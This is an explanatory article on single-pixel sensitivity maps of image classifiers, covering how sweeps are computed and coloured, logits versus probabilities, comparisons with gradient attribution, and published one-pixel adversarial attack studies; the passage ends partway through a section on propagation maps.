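# Single-pixel sensitivity maps of image classifiers: what they show and where they mislead

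## What is a single-pixel sweep, and how is the heat map made?

A single-pixel sweep is a way to find which parts of an image a classifier's output depends on. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as the ten digits. The sweep changes one pixel, runs the classifier again, records how much the output changed, and restores the pixel before moving to the next. This produces one number for each pixel. Plotting the numbers as colours at their pixels' positions gives a heat map with the same shape as the picture, called a sensitivity map.

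Researchers have not settled on one name for these heat maps. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" among the terms in use, and they cover quite different calculations. Some methods, including the sweep, alter the input and measure how the output changes. Others compute gradients, the rates at which a score changes for a very small change in each pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, use "sensitivity map" mainly for gradient-based maps. Maps made by different methods can look alike, and Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, warn that practitioners may interpret the same heat map differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

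### Images as numbers, classifiers as functions

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that LeCun, Cortes and Burges document in *The MNIST Database*. It has 60,000 images for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is stored as 784 numbers, each from 0 (empty background) to 255 (full ink). A tutorial, *A dress is not a pullover* (2022), prints part of one digit as numbers, mostly zeros with runs of values up to 253 where the pen passed.

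Each MNIST digit is shrunk to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then shifted so that its centre of mass is in the middle of the frame. The outermost pixels are therefore nearly always zero, and a given pixel position is roughly comparable across images. In the MNIST documentation, 255 means black, but many papers print the digits white on black. This is only a difference in display, and a "bright" pixel in this literature is one with a high value.

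A classifier for MNIST is a function from those 784 numbers to ten scores, one per digit. The raw scores are called logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. Most networks then turn them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_10))

Here z_c is the logit for class c and p_c is its probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every logit appears in the denominator, so the probability of a 3 can fall when the logit for 8 rises, even if the logit for 3 doesn't change. A sweep can record either the logit or the probability, and the two resulting maps may differ.

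A class-average image, the pixel-by-pixel mean of all images in one class, is easily mistaken for a sensitivity map. Both are 28 by 28 grids, and both may look like a blurred digit. The newsletter post *The simplest ML model* averages all the 3s and, separately, all the 7s to get an "idealized" version of each digit. *A dress is not a pullover* uses the two averages to judge whether a new image is a 3 or a 7. A class average summarises the data and can be computed before any network is trained, whereas a sensitivity map describes how one particular classifier behaves.

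### The procedure

Before starting, the experimenter makes three choices. One is the base image, the picture to be altered. Another is the output to read: the logit or the probability, and for which class. The last is the change to make, which usually means picking a replacement value v, such as 0. The rest is mechanical:

1. Run the classifier on the base image x and store the chosen output, S(x).
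2. Set pixel i to the replacement value v and leave every other pixel alone.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and store the difference, M_i = S(x) − S(x with pixel i set to v).
4. Restore pixel i to its original value.
5. Move on to the next pixel and repeat from step 2 until none are left.
6. Arrange the stored differences in the shape of the image and colour them.

Suppose the logit for "7" is 5.0 on the untouched image. If blanking one pixel lowers it to 4.8, that position gets a value of +0.2. If blanking the neighbouring pixel raises it to 5.1, that position gets −0.1. Each value is the original logit minus the new one, so a positive value means that blanking the pixel lowered the logit. Some programs subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign, so a map is ambiguous unless its convention is stated.

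Step 4 matters because without it the changes would accumulate, and the value for the last pixel would be measured on an image in which nearly all the other pixels had already been changed.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use this procedure with a replacement value of zero in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They call it Occlusion-1 and compare gradient-based methods against it. In *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?*, Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag (2026) apply what they call a leave-one-pixel-out analysis to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same 28 by 28 format as MNIST. They set each pixel to zero in turn and record the change in the probability of the class the network originally predicted.

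The choice of class is easiest to notice when the classifier is wrong. One of the two maps that Jalili Torkamani and colleagues publish is of a pair of trousers that their network classified as a bag, with a probability of 48.6%. The map marks the pixels whose removal lowers the score for "bag". Someone looking for signs of trouser legs would need the map for "trouser", which would be different. Making it requires no extra runs, because the classifier returns all ten scores each time, and a program that stores them all can produce all ten maps.

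### Where the method comes from

The idea of removing one input at a time predates its use on neural networks for images. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining a single prediction by comparing it with the prediction the model makes without one of the input values. The inputs could be any attributes in a data table. Ras and colleagues count this work among the foundations of perturbation-based methods, which compare a network's output on an input with its output on a modified copy.

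The best-known version for pictures came five years later, in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a network trained on 1.3 million photographs was finding the object in a scene or just relying on its surroundings, so they slid a grey square over the photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. This technique is called occlusion, and it covers a patch larger than one pixel. Their map shows the probability itself, so low values mark the important places, whereas high values do on a map of differences. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classifies the technique as "input modification" and describes the square moving in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, the same scan that a single-pixel sweep makes.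 It also mentions a variant that fills the patch with random pixel values instead of grey.

Shrinking the square to one pixel gives the single-pixel sweep, but Ancona and colleagues found that patch size strongly affects the map, so the two methods are not interchangeable. Larger patches can also produce a map with one value per pixel. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), a window of 5 by 5 pixels moves across the image one pixel at a time, and each pixel receives the average drop in probability over all the windows that contain it (25 windows, away from the edges). The result has the resolution of a single-pixel map, but its values don't measure the effect of changing one pixel alone.

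### One real image, a blank canvas, or many images averaged

People run the same loop on different base images and describe the results in the same words, which causes a lot of confusion.

The most common version alters the pixels of one real image. It shows which single pixels, if replaced by v, would move the prediction for that image, and in which direction. The result applies only to that image. Jalili Torkamani and colleagues accordingly present their maps as qualitative insight into individual predictions and make no claim about the model as a whole. The sweep can also miss pixels that matter, depending on the replacement value. If v is 0, every background pixel already has that value, so replacing it changes nothing and the map is exactly zero there. For example, ink in the hollow centre of a handwritten 0 might matter a great deal to the classifier, but a sweep that only erases ink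 cannot detect this.

Another version starts from a blank canvas, with all 784 pixels at zero, and measures how the classifier responds as one pixel at a time is lit. Because the change adds ink, it is natural to reverse the subtraction and take the score with the dot minus the score for the empty canvas. This sweep can detect an effect at the centre of the 0, where a dot might lower the score for that digit. It needs no example image and produces a single set of ten maps for the classifier. However, nobody writes a digit as one dot, so the maps describe behaviour on inputs that the classifier was never trained to handle.

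We can also sweep many real images and average the maps position by position. The averaged map shows where changing a pixel usually moves the score over that set of images. This makes sense on MNIST because the digits are centred, but in ordinary photographs a dog may stand anywhere in the frame, so the average spreads its effects over the whole grid. Changes with opposite signs can also cancel. If blanking a pixel lowers the score by 0.1 in half of the images and raises it by 0.1 in the other half, the average is zero, the same as for a pixel that never affects the score. Averaging the absolute changes gives 0.1 but loses their direction.

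Sweeping a class-average image generally gives a different map from sweeping each image separately and averaging the maps. The first method sweeps a single blurry base image and takes 784 altered runs, while the second takes 784,000 for 1,000 images. The two maps would be identical if the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, but neural networks are not weighted sums.

### Cost, and why the inside of the model can stay closed

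A sweep runs the classifier once per pixel, plus once on the unaltered base image. An MNIST image needs 784 altered runs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for larger networks, needs 50,176, or 64 times as many, and each run usually takes longer because the network is bigger. Treating red, green and blue as separate inputs requires even more runs, because a colour image of this size has more than 150,000 input values (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*).

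How long this takes depends on the hardware. At a rate of, for example, a thousand images a second, the digit takes less than a second and the photograph about fifty. The altered images do not depend on each other, so a program can send them through the network in large batches. Abhishek and Kamath cite an average of 70 minutes per explanation for a related method on a large network. That figure does not apply to the plain sweep, because the related method estimates the effect of removing a patch by sampling plausible contents for it, while the sweep uses a single fixed value. For big images, people often cover patches and skip positions. In his lecture notes *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret uses a square of 32 by 32 pixels that moves two pixels at a time, although he says that ideally there would be as many positions as pixels.

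Each step of the sweep needs only an image going in and a score coming out. The experimenter does not have to know the network's architecture or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and the same loop works on a classifier that is not a neural network. Gradient methods take far less computation, since one pass forward through the network and one pass back give a value for every pixel, but they need access to the parameters. A sweep can in principle run on a commercial system over the internet, provided that the system returns scores. If it returns only the name of the winning class, the map will be nearly empty, because changing one pixel seldom changes the winner.

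### Colouring the map

Plotting the stored differences means turning signed numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found this step "surprisingly nuanced", with a large effect on the impression a map gives.

A signed scale uses two colours that meet at a neutral shade for zero. In Fleuret's maps, red marks places where covering the image lowers the score, and blue marks places where covering it makes the classifier more confident. Ancona and colleagues use red and blue in the same way. An absolute scale shows only the size of the change, not its sign, often from black to white. A bright spot may therefore be a pixel that supports the class or one that counts against it. Ancona and colleagues left a well-known gradient method out of their comparison because it discards this distinction.

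Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for colour photographs with the absolute scale, which ignores sign. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign, though both are balls. In MNIST, the ink always contrasts with the background in the same direction, so the sign has a consistent meaning and there is little reason to drop it.

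If a few pixels have far larger values than the others, they use up the colour range, and the rest of the map may look almost entirely black. *SmoothGrad* caps such values at the 99th percentile. On a 28 by 28 map, about eight pixels then look equal, even if one had ten times the effect of another. The cap makes the map easier to read, but the caption should mention it.

Rescaling is probably the most misleading habit because plotting software commonly does it automatically, stretching the colour range to fit each map's own smallest and largest values. Suppose two maps have the same pattern, but the most influential pixel shifts the probability by 0.3 in one and by 0.0003 in the other. Rescaled separately, the two heat maps are identical, and the second seems to show a strong dependence where there is practically none. Single-pixel maps are especially prone to this problem because their values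 are expected to be tiny. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that "individual pixels carry little information".

Some rescaling also moves the zero point. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* shifts its maps until no value is negative, then divides so that the values sum to 1. Three pixels with effects of −0.02, 0 and +0.02 become 0, one third and two thirds. The pixel with no effect now has a third of the total, and effects a hundred times smaller would give the same three numbers. The step is reasonable in that paper because it measures how spread out each map is, using a measure that requires values that sum to 1. A reader who wants to know how much a pixel matters needs the original units. Maps meant for comparison should share one colour scale, with zero at the neutral shade and a colour bar marked in logits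 or probability.

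## What does each value in the map measure?

Each number in a sensitivity map is a difference between two outputs of the classifier:

M_i = S(x) − S(x with pixel i set to v)

The map's value at a pixel can change with the output S, the base image x or the replacement value v, even when the classifier and the pixel's position stay the same. This is easiest to see with a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

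### A score that is a weighted sum

Suppose the score for a class multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

The constant b is the same for every image, and changing pixel i from x_i to v alters only one term of the sum. Therefore M_i = w_i (x_i − v), the pixel's weight times the decrease in its value.

Take an image of just three pixels with values (1, 1, 0), where 1 is full ink and 0 is background. Let the weights be (2, −1, 3) and let b be 0. The score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. Three sweeps with different replacement values give these maps:

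| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Value in the image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M_i with v = 0 (erase) | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| M_i with v = 1 (fill in) | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| M_i with v = 0.5 (grey) | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Erasing lowers the score by 2 at pixel 1, raises it by 1 at pixel 2, and doesn't change it at pixel 3, which is already blank. Filling in raises the score by 3 at pixel 3 and doesn't change it at pixels 1 and 2, which are already full. Someone who saw only the erasing map would conclude that the classifier ignores pixel 3, even though that pixel has the largest weight. The erasing map of an MNIST digit is zero across the blank background for the same reason.

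The sign also depends on v. A mid-grey pixel (0.5) with a weight of 2 gets +1 if we erase it (v = 0) and −1 if we fill it in (v = 1). In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) read positive values as evidence for a class and negative ones as evidence against it. Their method supports that reading better than a plain sweep because it averages the prediction over many plausible values for the removed pixels. With one fixed v, a positive value means only that the class scores higher with the original pixel than with the pixel set to v.

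Even the meaning of "set the pixel to zero" depends on how the program stores the image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST networks that give the same outputs for the same pictures, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but several methods that use zero as a reference point produce different maps. The same problem arises in the three-pixel classifier if we subtract 1 from every pixel and set b to 4. The scores don't change, but a program that sets pixels to 0 now fills them with ink, so it produces the map in the table's "fill in" row.

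### Finite changes and gradients

A gradient map records a slope instead of a difference. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a weighted sum like the one above, where the size of a weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient supplying the weights. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. For a change to one pixel it reads:

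S(x with pixel i set to v) ≈ S(x) + (v − x_i) g_i

where g_i is the gradient at pixel i. Rearranging gives M_i ≈ (x_i − v) g_i. If v is 0, the right-hand side becomes x_i g_i, a quantity that researchers plot in its own right under the name "gradient times input".

Ancona and colleagues show that, for v = 0, the value from the sweep exactly equals x_i times the *average* gradient at pixel i as that pixel goes from 0 to x_i, with all other pixels fixed. Gradient times input instead uses the gradient at x_i, the pixel's value in the real image. The two agree if the gradient is constant over that range, as it is for a weighted sum.

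The change predicted by the gradient differs from the actual change if the score curves. Suppose the score is the square of one pixel's value and the pixel is at 1, where the slope is 2. Dimming the pixel to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.19, while the gradient predicts 0.2. Erasing the pixel lowers the score by 1, while the gradient predicts 2. The change to the pixel is ten times larger, but the error is a hundred times larger, rising from 0.01 to 1. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which is about language models, proves more generally that where a smooth function curves, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change.

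Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each logit consists of straight pieces joined at kinks rather than a smooth curve. The gradient's prediction is exact until the change crosses a kink, and then it can be badly wrong. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay at 1. At full ink the gradient is zero, yet erasing the pixel removes the entire score. This is a simple case of saturation, where the output barely changes because there is already more than enough evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a function that flattens like this to argue against plain gradients. It requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature receive a non-zero value.

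An erasing sweep gives this pixel a value of 1. A sweep that only dimmed it to 0.6 would give zero, as the gradient does. A large step is therefore useful, but it makes the image less natural, and the classifier's output may be less trustworthy on such an image.

The gradient and the erasing sweep measure different things, and neither is a faulty version of the other. Ancona and colleagues give the example of someone who has put 100,000 dollars into an investment that returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and 1,000 dollars into one that returns 10. The next dollar should go into the second investment, but most of the final capital (105,000 of 115,000 dollars) comes from the first. The gradient is like the return on the next dollar, and the erasing sweep is like the amount each investment brought in. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and the sweep a "global" one, where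 "global" means measured against a baseline such as zero. Both describe a single input, not the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

### How stable is the gradient?

Gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy, with strong values scattered over pixels that seem meaningless to people. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. They added one very faint pattern of random noise to a photograph in small steps. A person could not tell the final version from the original, and the network classified every version correctly. At each step they recorded the gradients for one pixel's red, green and blue values as fractions of the largest gradient in the image, and these fractions fluctuated strongly. A pixel can therefore rank quite differently in the gradient maps of two photographs that look the same.

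The proposed remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Noise of about 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

It is less clear what the smoothed map describes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that some of the graininess reflects sharp transitions in the network, which ReLU units encourage. They tested this by training otherwise identical networks with a smoothed version of ReLU. On their measure of graininess, SmoothGrad lowered the score of the plain gradient maps from 0.390 to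 0.286 for a ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 for a network with smoothed units. SmoothGrad had therefore removed graininess that reflected the ReLU network's actual behavior.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal and Alam, 2026) still describes gradient maps as often noisy and unstable, and it too changes the training instead of the map. Training on images altered to fool the network made the maps sparser and less sensitive to small changes in the input. However, it could also make a map change when the prediction stayed the same and the logits barely changed. Adding a smoothing step inside the network reduced this side effect.

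A single-pixel sweep with a large step averages the slope over a range of values, so some of the fluctuation should cancel out. But it averages only along the direction of the pixel it changes. Zintgraf and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret when they removed one pixel at a time from photographs, so they preferred larger patches.

### One-pixel occlusion compared with gradient methods

Ancona and colleagues also tested how well each method's values predict the effect of larger changes. They picked random groups of inputs, set every input in a group to zero at once, and measured the change in the score. They then correlated this change with the sum of the values the method had assigned to those inputs. The groups ranged from a single input to about 80% of all inputs, and the tests covered MNIST, two collections of colour photographs and a collection of film reviews.

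One-pixel occlusion has a perfect correlation for sets of one by definition, since each value is the measured change. The correlation fell steadily as the sets grew in every experiment, although on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues conclude that occlusion is the better method for finding the few most important inputs. For the joint effect of many inputs, they recommend methods such as Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as all pixels move together from a baseline, often a blank image, to the real image.

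One of their examples is a handwritten 0. Integrated Gradients gave high values to the empty middle of the digit and one-pixel occlusion did not. Many people would prefer the former map, because an empty middle seems a good reason to call something a 0. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in the order that each map ranked them. At first the score changed faster with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that each pixel in the middle matters little alone, while removing several of them together lowers the score. (With zero as the baseline, the background could get a value at all only if the program stored it as something other than zero.)

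On Inception V3, the largest photograph network that Ancona and colleagues tested, the gradient methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed, because that network behaved almost like a weighted sum of its inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can get the sums right for sets of every size unless the network is exactly a weighted sum, because one number per pixel can't describe how pixels act in combination.

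### Logits or probabilities

So far S could be any output, but the choice between logits and probabilities can change a map as much as the choice of v. The two maps published by Jalili Torkamani and colleagues show why. Both plot changes in probability, one for the trousers that the network mistook for a bag (probability 48.6%) and the other for an ankle boot that it classified correctly (99.6%).

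Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how fast the softmax probability p_c of a class changes with the logits:

- with the class's own logit, at the rate p_c (1 − p_c)
- with the logit of a rival class k, at the rate −p_c p_k

In a model with two classes, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 when p is 0.486 and about 0.004 when p is 0.996. The same small change in the logit therefore changes the probability about 60 times less in the confident case. This also holds for ten classes if the other nine logits do not change. If the maps for the trousers and the boot shared one colour scale, the boot's map could look almost blank even if its pixels changed the logit just as much.

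The probability map vanishes when the classifier is extremely confident. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows a photograph of an axolotl that a network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. A gradient-based heat map highlighted the animal when it was computed from the logit, but not when it was computed from the probability. A sweep would have the same problem, because programs commonly store such a probability as exactly 1 both before and after the pixel change, which makes the difference 0.

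A class's probability can also change when only a rival class's logit changes. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the leading class had a probability of about 0.67. If blanking a pixel raises the runner-up's logit from 1 to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the leading class's probability drops to about 0.47. The probability map shows +0.20 at this pixel, and the logit map shows 0. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for a related reason. They were generating images that score highly for a class, and if they had used probabilities, the procedure could have succeeded just by lowering the scores of other classes.

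Sometimes the rivals are exactly what one wants to know about. Zintgraf and colleagues examined an elephant photograph for which the three top-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit maps looked much alike, since similar features raise all three scores. The probability maps differed, and pointed to the ears as what decided between the three. Cai's derivation for gradient-based heat maps explains this contrast. Applied to a sweep, it gives an approximation for small changes:

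change in p_c ≈ p_c × the sum over rivals k of p_k (M_c − M_k)

where M_c and M_k are the values from the logit maps for class c and rival k. What remains in a probability map is the difference between a class and its rivals, with the most probable rivals counting most.

A more basic objection to logits is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this amount can depend on the image in any way. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every image and have completely different logit maps. The paper concludes that the logit of a single class is meaningless on its own. The gradients of real networks still look orderly, and the paper proposes that this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what the images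 in each class look like, which partly matches the real data. Lerma and Lucas also prefer probabilities in general, but make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the network is confident.

The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid both problems. Zintgraf and colleagues plot differences in log-odds, using base-2 logarithms, and call them "weight of evidence". The table shows what happens when blanking a pixel lowers the class's own logit by 0.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. It uses natural logarithms and includes log p because Lerma and Lucas suggest it as a third option.

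| Output read | Drop at p = 0.486 | Drop at p = 0.996 | Depends on rival logits | Unaffected by adding the same amount to all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.1 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Probability | 0.025 | 0.0004 | yes | yes |
| Log of probability | 0.053 | 0.0004 | yes | yes |
| Log-odds | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |

The log-odds are probably the best default for comparing maps across images. A program should calculate them from the logits, since a probability rounded to 1 gives infinite odds. A change in the log-odds can't show whether the class's own logit fell or another class's logit rose, so all the logits are worth keeping as well.

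### An effect on the model's output

Each value measures the effect of changing one pixel in one image to v on the chosen output. Abhishek and Kamath stress that perturbation results are specific to "the exact subset and modification" of the input. The effect of a different replacement value, or of changing two pixels together, must be measured separately.

The values can be read as shares of the score for the weighted sum, but this reading can fail for other scores. In the weighted sum, the erasing values 2, −1 and 0 add up to 1, which is the score of the image minus the score of a blank one. But if the score is the product of two pixels, both at 1, erasing either one removes the entire score, so the two values add up to 2, twice the actual score. Sarpong and Commey explain that occlusion measures what a pixel adds when all the others are present, and leaves out every other combination.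 The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages over all combinations, and its shares do add up. For 784 pixels there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, so in practice people have to approximate it.

The value also does not describe the pictured object. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A gradient map may highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the "rooster" score, even though the flowers are not a sign of a rooster. Samek and colleagues say that such a map explains a variation in the output, not the output itself. The same caution applies to a sweep. If blanking a flower pixel raises the "rooster" score, the blanking caused the classifier's output to change, but this is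 not evidence about roosters or flowers.

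## What have single-pixel changes revealed about real classifiers?

### Trousers, a bag and an ankle boot

Jalili Torkamani and colleagues made their two Fashion-MNIST maps in November 2026 as a side analysis in a study of network size. They trained eight fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and kept the one that did best on images set aside for that choice. It has three hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units and 561,470 parameters. It classified 88.77% of the test images correctly.

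In the map of the folded trousers that the network mistook for a bag, the influential pixels lie along the outline and across the interior. Jalili Torkamani and colleagues think this pattern fits the trousers' broad, bag-like appearance. In the map of the correctly classified ankle boot, the influential pixels cluster around the toe and the heel. Jalili Torkamani and colleagues take the two examples as a hint that the network relies on shape and boundaries, but not as evidence about the model as a whole.

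Their caution is justified. The network classifies 97% of trousers correctly, so a map of one of its rare mistakes is a poor guide to how it recognises the other 97%. An erasing sweep also can't detect the effect of brightening a blank background pixel, such as one just in front of the toe that would make the boot look like a different shoe. And each network was trained only once, with no fixed random seed, so a second run would produce a somewhat different network and perhaps different maps.

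### The one-pixel attack

The best-known experiment with single pixels had another aim, which was to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) had already tried picking a pixel at random and changing it strongly, and a few attempts were often enough on low-resolution images. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the random picks with a search called differential evolution:

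1. Draw 400 random candidates. Each consists of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values.
2. Apply each candidate to the original photograph, run the classifier and record the probability of the class of interest.
3. Make 400 new candidates. Each one starts from a randomly chosen old candidate and adds half the difference between two others.
4. Compare each new candidate with its counterpart in the old set and keep the better of the two.
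5. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the probability passes a chosen threshold.

Like a sweep, the search needs only the classifier's outputs. Su and colleagues tested it mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They attacked three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image instead of connecting every unit to every pixel. The table gives the share of images for which some one-pixel change altered the classifier's answer.

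| Network | Kaggle images, search | Kaggle images, random changes | Original test images, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolution network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 71.66% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The last column is more informative than the first, which people usually quote. The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 contains blurred and rotated pictures and some with bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included images that the networks already got wrong, counting the network's answer as the correct one. On the original test set they used only correctly classified images, and the success rates fell to between a third and a half of the earlier figures.

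A one-pixel attack on AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, also changed its answer on about 16% of 105 images. When the attack succeeded, the wrong class had an average probability of only 23%, which can still be the highest among 1,000 classes. The search effort was the same as for CIFAR-10, although these images have about 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have found more successful attacks.

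These changes affected only one pixel but altered it strongly, moving each colour channel by an average of 123 to 158 steps on a scale of 255.

*AESOP* (2023) tested every possible single-pixel change to the 10,000 MNIST test images. It tried all 256 grey values at each of the 784 positions, or 200,704 versions of each digit. The most accurate of its three convolutional networks misclassified 0.22% of the unaltered digits. It misclassified at least one version of 2.16% of the digits, about ten times as many, but for the remaining 98% or so, no single-pixel change produced an error.

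### Newer models

These networks are all old, and there is little evidence on their successors. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. Nearly all the measurements are on conventional convolutional networks, often with MNIST or CIFAR-10. Morshed and colleagues found almost no standardised results for vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, or for the image-reading parts of multimodal models such as CLIP. They caution against taking this gap as evidence that newer designs are either safer or more fragile.

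Changes to more than one pixel are better studied. *Pixle* (2022) reports a version of Su and colleagues' search that could alter five pixels. It succeeded on 64.7% of CIFAR-10 images against one residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers). Against a deeper residual network, it succeeded on only 21.0% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of reduced ImageNet photographs. Later attacks are much more effective. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a transformer called XCiT classified only 30.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly when an existing gradient-based attack could change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 2% of the picture with thin marks, or about a thousand pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. It fooled two transformers and a modern convolutional network at least 98% of the time.

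Recent models are therefore still vulnerable to sparse changes. How often one pixel is enough for them remains an open question.

### Fixed values and worst values

A sweep and an attack can give very different impressions of the same pixel. The sweep uses one replacement value v everywhere. A worst-value search looks for the most damaging value at each position:

W_i = the largest value of S(x) − S(x with pixel i set to v), over all allowed v

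Suppose that turning a pixel black raises the correct class's logit by 0.1, while turning it yellow lowers the logit by 2. A sweep with black gives −0.1, so the pixel looks unimportant, but the worst-value map gives +2. W_i can never be negative, because the allowed values include the pixel's original one, which leaves the logit unchanged. A worst-value map therefore shows how much damage is possible at each position, but not whether the pixel's present value helps or hurts the class.

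The attack reduces this further, to a single position and colour and a record of whether the answer changed. Whether the answer changes depends partly on how close the image already was to another class. The same drop of 2 in the top class's logit changes the answer if the runner-up is 1 behind but not if it is 5 behind.

The most damaging replacement colours are often far from neutral. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) tested a classifier that detects dividing cells in tissue images. The search mostly used pure yellow, which appeared in 2,214 attacks. *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (2021) found that, on the same kind of images, more effective attacks change the pixel's colour more. A sweep that uses only black or grey could miss this weakness.

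Trying every colour is impractical for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion altered images to test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, adapt differential evolution so that one search returns many damaging pixels. Their version penalises candidates that lie close together, so the search spreads out and produces a map of vulnerable positions. They argue that explanation methods which set removed pixels to a fixed value such as 0 often miss these regions.

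Estimating a pixel's effect from the gradient takes less computation than measuring it, but the estimates are unreliable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the effect that the gradient predicts for a full one-pixel change with the measured effect. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. These measurements come from the middle of few-pixel attacks, so the estimates might be better on clean images. The gradient was more useful for choosing a colour. Setting each channel to its minimum or maximum gives eight extreme colours, and choosing by the gradient's signs found the most damaging of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the CIFAR-10 networks, against 12.5% by chance. A sweep that tries all eight at every pixel needs 8,192 runs for a CIFAR-10 image. It could miss a damaging colour in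 between, but it is probably a good compromise.

Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026), in *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*, measure how far a pixel's value must move before the classifier's answer could change. Their "pixel fragility" measure relies on a special network built from minimum and maximum operations. A single unit determines each score in this network, so they can calculate the distance directly. A pixel that needs a change of 0.1 and one that needs 0.9 would both count as successes in an attack, but the first is far more fragile.

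### How one pixel spreads through the layers

Changing one pixel in a thousand can strongly affect a deep network. Vargas and Su (2019) traced this effect through the network's layers in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Vargas and Su ran a residual network on the original image and on the altered one, subtracted the corresponding feature maps, and plotted the largest difference at each position in each layer. They call the result a propagation map.

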